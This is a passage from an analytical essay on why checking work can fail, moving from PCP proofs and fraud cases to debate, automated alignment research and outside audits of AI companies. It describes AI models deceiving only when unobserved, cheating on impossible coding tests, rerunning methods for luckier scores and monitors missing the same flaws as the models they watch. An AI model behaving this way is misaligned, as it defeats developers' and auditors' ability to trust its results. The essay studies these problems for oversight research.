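The producer might try to fill the table with whatever entries would pass. To prevent this, the checker also picks two random groups and looks up their entries, along with the entry for a third group made of the digits that belong to exactly one of them. The first two entries determine what the third must be. A table that nearly always passes this test must be close to the table for some real set of 1,000 digits, and every such set breaks a rule.

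The producer could still falsify a few entries where it expects the checker to look. So the checker always works out the entry it wants from two others, each individually random, rather than reading it directly. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) describes codes that allow this, which are common in proofs of the general theorem.

The toy table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, and a computer could solve the puzzle easily anyway. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, is much more powerful. For every problem in NP, a producer can write a proof of manageable length that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* calls this result "stunning." According to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a false claim survives one round of such a test with probability at most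 one half, and σ rounds with probability at most 2^−σ.

*On the Work of Madhu Sudan*, an account of one of the theorem's contributors, emphasises that the encoding exposes an error however hard a cheat tries to hide it. The producer may know the whole procedure, but has to fix the proof before learning which places the checker will read. Those places must be random, because a checker who always read the same few bits would in effect be relying on a proof only a few bits long, as *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) points out. Stored urine samples work for a similar reason, since the athlete hands them over before anyone chooses the test.

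So a check can work even when the producer has a motive to deceive and supplies the evidence, and the checker inspects only a sample. But auditors can't simply adopt the method, because it tests whether something satisfies precise rules, and a forged invoice can satisfy every rule of bookkeeping. Likewise, no encoding of Bre-X's assay results would have shown whether there was gold in the ground.

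Software can also undermine checking. Some systems use proofs to let one computer convince another that it ran a program correctly. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a library for one such system that accepted a value from the producer without fully checking it. A malicious producer could have "proved" false equations of a certain type, even though the underlying proof system was sound.

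### Wentworth and Christiano's rival answers

Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how often checking is easier than producing, and they give different explanations of what makes checking hard. Wentworth attributes the difficulty to the combination of an adversary and a claim about every case. In his example of checking whether programs stop, the checker must handle any program someone might submit. He argues that fraud is easier to catch than to commit only if nobody expects the checker to catch most of it.

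Christiano thinks that most of the difficulty arises because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one flaw, while a defender has to search everywhere. But the defender has an advantage, because a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. A customer who can't find the flaws in a piece of work could therefore employ someone else to look for them. Christiano also points out that customers can refuse work that is hard to judge. For example, someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is barely over can ask for a taller pile.

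Neither half of Wentworth's answer is enough to make checking fail. OpenAI's theorem covers infinitely many formulas, and checking its proof in Lean would have protected readers even from a hostile author. An adversary isn't necessary either, since the *BMJ*'s reviewers failed without one. But his answer describes well what happens when the producer supplies no proof and the checker has to judge the work alone, as is usual outside mathematics.

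Christiano's answer fits several of the frauds. Carlisle worked hard to find the copied blocks in one trial's spreadsheet, but anyone could confirm them afterwards. His answer fits other cases less well, such as an unnecessary filling or an inflated bond rating, where a flaw can be hard to prove even when somebody suspects it.

Confirming a flaw also doesn't confirm that no others remain. If an expert finds a flaw, the producer fixes it, and the expert then finds another, the customer still doesn't know how many are left. Christiano replies that customers need only a meaningful chance of catching a dishonest producer, not certainty. The inspection game partly supports him, since a small chance of getting caught can deter a violation if the fine is large enough and the producer cares about the fine.

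Christiano and Wentworth also disagree about what the evidence shows. Christiano looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that lay people could recognise the trick quickly once someone explained it. Wentworth fairly objects that people wouldn't notice the examples that are truly hard to recognise, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano reasonably answers that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that in software they can settle whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack.

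### A flaw that neither side can find

Christiano's own work produced a harder case. In 2020 he and Beth Barnes were testing debate as a way for people to judge questions beyond their expertise. Two debaters defend opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. If one lies, the other should be able to point out the flaw, and the judge only has to confirm it.

*Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics than the debaters. These debates led to a problem called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater could make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, without either side knowing where. The honest debater could be sure that the conclusion was wrong and still be unable to show the judge the mistake.

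Suppose a debater claims that a number of 2,048 binary digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. He divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. His opponent knows he is wrong, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but she can't say which range contains the smaller factor. Anyone who could always identify the right range could keep narrowing it until they found the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers.

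Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, since he doesn't know which range it is either. Here his opponent could explain the quick test to the judge, but many false arguments have no such short rebuttal. The judge can't just reject any argument that the other side says has a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could then defeat every long, truthful argument by claiming the same thing.

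Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a repair in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into steps. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each step is true and doesn't have to find the bad step. The prover then has to choose an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low.

In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The remaining 0.1% chances add up to 100%, so these estimates are consistent with the whole argument being certainly false. The dishonest prover needs to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but he can't pick one because he doesn't know where the factor is, so his argument fails even though nobody has found the flaw.

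The repair can make it harder for a truthful prover to win. Suppose the prover has an argument with 1,000 steps, all true and all essential. An estimator could also give each of these steps 99.9%, and the prover would have to convince the judge that the right figure was 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the truthful side has a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. They prove that, under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one. It is an open question how many important truths have stable arguments.

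Christiano's answer therefore needs a condition. The ease of confirming a flaw helps only if someone can find the flaw, or if the rules put the burden on the producer when nobody can determine whether the argument is sound.

### Three candidates for the core of the problem

None of the five features is necessary on its own, except possibly late truth. A more general condition might lie behind them, and one candidate is that the evidence is easier to fake than the claimed property is to deliver. This fits Bre-X, where faking a sample cost almost nothing. It also fits formal proofs, which nobody can fake unless the checker has a bug.

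Checking can fail even when nobody fakes anything, because honest errors also get past checkers. For fraud, comparing the cost of faking with the cost of delivering the real thing is slightly wrong, because a cheat compares the cost and risk of faking with the reward for passing. Nobody could have put a gold deposit under Busang at any price, so the cost of delivering one hardly matters. Checking can also work when faking is easy. In Gujarat, writing down a false reading took no effort under either system, but auditors did it much less often when engineers were repeating some of the auditors' measurements.

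Another candidate is that the location of the flaws depends on the check. This explains why the detection rate for honest errors is such a poor guide to the detection of fraud, and it covers poor methods that spread without anyone intending to deceive. But it isn't necessary. Schroter and her colleagues put the same errors in the same places for every *BMJ* reviewer, and the reviewers still missed most of the major ones. It isn't sufficient either, because adapting to a check helps only if the check has a gap. Someone who fakes a probabilistically checkable proof will almost certainly get caught, however they adapt it to the checking procedure.

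The remaining candidate for an essential feature is that nobody able and willing to act learns the truth in time. Taken literally, this is almost a tautology, since anyone who knew about the harm and was able and willing to stop it would presumably have done so. It becomes a real claim if we set aside the check itself and consider whether anyone else would have found out. The buyer of a leaking kettle finds out within a day, while drivers of Volkswagen's diesel cars didn't find out for years. In Chile, shoppers who bought hake in September could see that the vendor was selling it, but they had little reason to report the sale because they wanted the fish.

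The lack of feedback from experience explains why some missed flaws go on doing harm while others are a minor nuisance. It can't explain why a check misses a flaw, because inspectors also miss leaking kettles, and those leaks show up in use. It also isn't sufficient for checking to fail. Nobody will ever learn by experience whether OpenAI's algorithm is as fast as claimed, yet the proof is still safe to accept.

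The last two candidates work better together, if we require only that the check has a gap, not that flaws adapt to it. Flawed work passes when a check has a gap and flaws fall into it, whether through deceit, selection or plain difficulty. The harm continues when nobody else who would act finds out in time. The false Collatz proof met only the first condition. It passed through a gap in Lean's kernel, but within three days another researcher had reduced it to a short demonstration of the bug, and de Moura's team pushed a fix an hour after the researcher reported it.

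Talk of gaps can also become a tautology if people identify them only after something has gone wrong. But people can often identify gaps in advance. Anyone could have pointed out that a monitor that runs every sixth day misses the other five, or that peer reviewers don't see a paper's code.

In this account, each of the original features plays a role, but none is essential. A motive to deceive leads producers to look for gaps. Producer-supplied evidence and predictable samples tend to create gaps, but a sound procedure can use both safely. Learning the truth late doesn't create a gap, but it lets the damage grow. One obvious weakness is that the cases that suggested this account can't also confirm it.

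### Is capture a separate cause?

Capture doesn't seem to fit at first, because a captured verifier can pass work it knows is flawed, and the check itself may have no gap. The rating agency that Griffin and Tang studied left some AAA ratings in place even though its own monitors' figures didn't support them. The agency had the information and was able to act, so it presumably lacked the will.

In Gujarat, auditors who skipped their measurements never learned the truth. In both cases, capture removed someone who would otherwise have learned the truth and acted on it. Capture is therefore one reason that nobody able and willing to act learns the truth in time.

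If this is right, capture should do little damage where other people can easily check for themselves. OpenAI's proof is a good test. The company reported that its own Lean proof had passed, and it had as much to gain from that result as any rating agency has from a AAA rating. But anyone with the files can repeat the check with a checker that OpenAI didn't write. So a verifier's interest in passing the work isn't enough to make checking fail either. Gujarat's audit reforms are weaker evidence for the same point, because they added repeat measurements and cut the auditors' ties to the plants at the same time.

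People may be free to repeat a check but lack the resources to do it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. When the company asked Xena's author to look at it, his own computer ran out of memory. He could complete the check only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. If hardly anyone can repeat a check without the producer's help, people are again relying on a few verifiers, and it matters what those verifiers stand to gain.

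Capture also needs its own remedy because an approval can discourage other people from checking for themselves. An investor who trusts a AAA rating has little reason to study the loans behind the bond. A captured verifier can therefore be worse than none, since the investor would have been more careful with an unrated bond.

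## How far the pattern applies to AI systems and their developers

An AI company has to check its own models before it relies on them, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe what the company reports. In the first check, the AI system is the producer and the company is the checker, while in the second the company is the producer. The two checks are connected because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to check it leniently.

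### Three explanations for a clean test

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares testing AI systems to drug testing in cycling. Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times in a row and seemed unusually clean while many of his rivals were failing drug tests. More than five years after his last win, an investigation concluded that he had been doping and had led an exceptionally sophisticated operation to hide it.

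Suppose developers notice that a model sometimes deceives people, change its training, and then find fewer cases. Karnofsky says the model may have become more honest, become better at deceiving, or begun to deceive only when nobody is likely to notice. The test results look the same in each case. He adds that the last outcome could still be useful if people can audit the model often enough in real use.

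He guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen because people could test its cars on ordinary roads and work out what the software did. Both may be impossible with a very capable AI system. Nobody can safely test what it would do with a real chance to seize power, and people understand little about how such systems reach their decisions.

Armstrong and Volkswagen both had an obvious motive to cheat. It is much less clear when an AI system has anything like a motive, so someone who doubts that it has one can reasonably question the comparison.

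### What training for approval leaves behind

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a popular plan for using AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Under this plan, each model helps produce the evidence on whether its successor is safe. This evidence goes into a single estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if no model is trying to sabotage the research.

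Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about how a model will behave after release. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, training discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, and it may reward missed errors that make the work more convincing. The remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that reviewers tend to miss. They survive through selection, like the poor methods that spread through science because journals keep publishing the results.

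Suppose a model makes 100 errors in every 1,000 answers, of which 60 are obvious and 40 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 58 in total. If training removes 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 42 remain, and reviewers catch nine of them. The model now makes 58% fewer errors, but reviewers see an 84% drop.

Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect errors that people miss. AI systems can make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. They can produce more work than anyone has time to review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too hard for people to follow.

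Even sound papers can together support a false conclusion. Suppose ten papers each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, there is at least a 10% chance that none of them can be trusted. Papers written by copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions.

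Researchers in other sciences also make errors of judgement, but later experiments often expose them. In alignment research, an error could lead a company to release a dangerous model, and the harm might come before anyone could correct the error.

Bowkis and colleagues argue for this but don't test it experimentally. They cite evidence that current models produce misleading work. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests in 45% of attempts at coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. But they concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The evidence shows that models make errors people wouldn't want, but it doesn't yet show that training has concentrated those errors where reviewers can't see them.

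### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

If better models make subtler errors, the same checker should catch fewer of them. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this with 15 language models in *Variation in Verification* (2025). Each model answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged answers from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers.

One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The comparison used only problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors didn't come from harder questions. Zhou and colleagues found in individual cases that weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which made the answer look sound.

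A strong model's answers can still be safer to accept than a weak model's. Suppose the weak model gets half of its answers wrong, the strong model gets a fifth wrong, and the checker passes every correct answer. With the detection rates above, 24% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 17% of the strong model's. The check roughly halves the weak model's error rate but lowers the strong model's by only three percentage points.

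A more capable checker wasn't always more accurate. On hard mathematical problems, the checkers' accuracy levelled off at around 65% even as they got better at solving problems themselves. Guessing would score 50%.

All these models are now old, and the questions had known answers, unlike many questions in alignment research. The strong model in the example also came from the same family as its checker, and other studies have found that models favour their own answers. That bias can't be the whole explanation, because nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. The study doesn't show why stronger models make subtler errors, and training for approval is only one possible cause.

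### Research that a number can judge

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of this work. He argues that people have a decent record of evaluating ordinary empirical science and research that aims to improve a measurable score, but a worse record with conceptual work such as philosophy. Alignment research includes all of these, so how well people can check it depends on the task.

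*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) deals with measurable problems. In this study, carried out in Anthropic's fellowship programme, AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, trying to raise the model's scores on several public benchmarks without seeing a further, hidden one. For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark.

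The hidden benchmark was valuable because the agents couldn't optimize for it. In a separate test, agents that optimized for only one benchmark found methods that didn't carry over to others.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its advantage was luck.

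The study also shows how a flaw can get through a well-designed check. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but no single drop was large enough to fail the test. Ten declines out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, although some of the cases shared a starting model.

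A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had run the same method again in the hope of a luckier score, much as a manufacturer might repeat a test and show only the best result. None of the 39 was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as winners. But the monitor and the agents were the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed cheating that the agents wouldn't have recognised either.

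Chen and colleagues agree with Bowkis and colleagues that the results may not extend to work without a reliable benchmark. The agents were good at raising a score that somebody else had chosen. Nobody has a reliable score for judging which safety research to trust, so these results give developers little reason to let the agents decide.

### When doing becomes cheaper than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this difference into an economic model. They imagine all the tasks in an economy and ask two questions about each. Can an AI system do it for less than a person's wage? Can a person check the result for less than the most that anyone would pay to have it checked? If m_A is the share of tasks that pass the first test and m_H the share that pass the second, the measurability gap is

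Δm = m_A − m_H.

In the model, the cost of doing a task falls as computing power and stored knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

wage of an expert × time until the truth comes out / the expert's experience.

A programming error may show up within milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years to show up. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost of checking, because the person who approved the work remains responsible for it during that time. Experience helps an expert judge sooner, but checking becomes more expensive if her wage rises faster than her experience. They therefore expect the gap between production and checking to widen. They also expect automation to remove many of the junior jobs in which future experts would have learned to check.

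The gap can understate the problem because it is the difference between two totals that may cover different tasks. Suppose AI systems can cheaply do 70 out of 100 tasks and people can afford to check 50, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is then 20 percentage points, even though AI systems can cheaply do 30 tasks that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues track the overlap separately and call it the verifiable share.

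The model predicts a widening gap from its assumptions about the two costs and doesn't estimate the gap from data. The waiting time may be the most useful part of the model, because people can sometimes shorten it. A machine-checked proof, for example, can settle a question that experience never would. Where no similar method is known, the model gives good reason to expect companies to use work they haven't checked, since each company gains from it while other people bear much of the risk.

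### What changes when the producer is a model

In some ways, a model is much easier to test than a person. Developers can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail of the situation each time, which nobody can do when auditing an executive. If the model misbehaves in one situation in 1,000, then 3,000 random trials have about a 95% chance of revealing it.

A fresh copy of a model also has no memory of earlier tests, so it can't learn the inspectors' habits as Chile's fish sellers did. Developers can still pass on that knowledge by accident if they train the model on its test results. No number of trials will help if the model misbehaves only in situations the testers can't create.

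Developers can store a model and examine it again years later with better methods, as testers do with Olympic urine samples, except that testing doesn't use up the model. They can also study the calculations inside it. Karnofsky thinks this might expose deception that a model's behaviour hides, because a model could probably disguise its answers much more easily than its internal workings. Researchers still only partly understand those workings.

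AI systems can check work as well as produce it. They can read everything, so developers don't have to rely on a sample. The monitor in the study by Chen and colleagues, for example, scanned the record of every attempt. But copies of one model might all miss nearly the same flaws, so running more copies of a checker is not like hiring more reviewers. Catalini and colleagues warn that, for this reason, using AI to check AI can create false confidence.

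Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than expected. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models from several companies, and nearly all of them struggled to catch the strongest models' errors.

Penalties also work differently for AI models. In an inspection game, the threat of a fine can deter a producer that cares about money. Developers who catch a model misbehaving usually retrain it, which changes how later versions behave but may not deter anything. Retraining could also select for misbehaviour that the check misses. The lessons about fines and reputation therefore apply more clearly to AI companies than to their models.

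### What an outside auditor can see

Buyers and governments can't inspect most of what happens inside an AI company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) found that most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary customers. It proposes four levels of audit.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
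| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, some private information, the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Internal documents, interviews, a partial view inside the models | Secret training runs, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | Full access to the models, training records, continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
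| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of deception that nobody has foreseen |

Audits at the lower two levels can find errors and carelessness but are less likely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues judged that the upper two were not yet feasible. They very roughly estimated the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for a first-level audit and several million dollars a year for the highest levels.

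An audit can also assess a model correctly but misjudge the company, since auditors might find that the best-known product is safe while staff use a riskier model internally. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) against testing only the final version of a model shortly before its release. It argues that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while a company is using the model in-house.

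These recommendations come partly from people who would benefit from them. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and Apollo wants to place its own evaluators inside companies. But their point about internal models doesn't depend on trusting them, since an evaluator can't test a model it doesn't know exists.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against letting companies choose and pay their auditors. Making the fee independent of the findings doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor may still hope the company will hire it again. They suggest that insurers, regulators or an industry fund could pay instead, but say there is too little evidence to recommend any one of them.

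Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the companies it evaluates, because it needs access to their future models and they grant that access voluntarily. Losing access could hurt a non-profit evaluator as much as losing a client hurts an audit firm, so the evaluator may have a similar reason to soften its conclusions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has worked with Anthropic under two sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the older terms and relied entirely on a report Anthropic had written about its own risks. Anthropic could cut any part of the review or block it altogether. It did neither, but a right to block reviews makes the published ones less informative, because the public would never see a blocked review.

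In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave up its veto over the team's reports but can still require narrow redactions. The company also said that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

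The first major result came in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

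Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other AI developers.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, so readers know that evidence is missing. But they can't assume the worst about it, the way a buyer would if a seller stayed silent for no good reason, because a company with nothing damaging to hide would also want to keep secrets from its competitors.

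Even so, the access revealed doubt that outsiders couldn't have seen. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not exactly false, but it left out this uncertainty.

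METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not do this job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers METR too small and objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR.

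METR's willingness to question the threshold is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic, but this wasn't a hard test, because Anthropic's chief executive had already warned publicly that AI was accelerating AI research. A finding that could delay an important release would be a harder test. The November reports also don't address the objection about withdrawing access.

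In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with four evaluators it had chosen: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay matters most when a finding concerns a model about to be released, because a warning after release may come too late to prevent harm.

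Because OpenAI has four evaluators, public scrutiny of the company depends less on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Working with several companies should make METR less dependent on any one of them and help it notice when one behaves unusually. But if the same few evaluators work with every company, anything they tend to overlook could go unnoticed at all of them.

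### Auditors by the end of December

More companies will soon have an outside auditor. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

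The table compares these arrangements using the features that accompany failed checks in other fields.

| Arrangement | What it removes or weakens | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's own report | Complete reliance on the company's interpretation | Evidence that the company wrote and selected, and its right to block the review |
| METR's access inside Anthropic | Reliance on selected evidence, payment by the company, the veto | Anthropic's choice of evaluator, its control over access, redactions |
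| OpenAI's four evaluators | Reliance on a single evaluator, some reliance on selected evidence | An agreed scope, redactions, possible delays |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The option of having no outside auditor, for companies that keep their promise | Probably the company's choice and payment of its auditor, and no legal duty to continue |

None of them removes the company's motive to look safe. They also leave auditors working from a sample, because a handful of people can't examine everything a large AI company does. They do little about harm that becomes visible only after a model is in use, except give evaluators a chance to find the problem sooner.

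The Gujarat reforms included two safeguards that these arrangements seem to lack: a neutral party assigned the auditors, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Having a neutral party assign evaluators would require companies to give up choosing their own. Repeating measurements should be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a factory's pollution can change between two visits but a stored model stays the same. A second evaluator could run the same tests on the model and check whether the first reported the results accurately.
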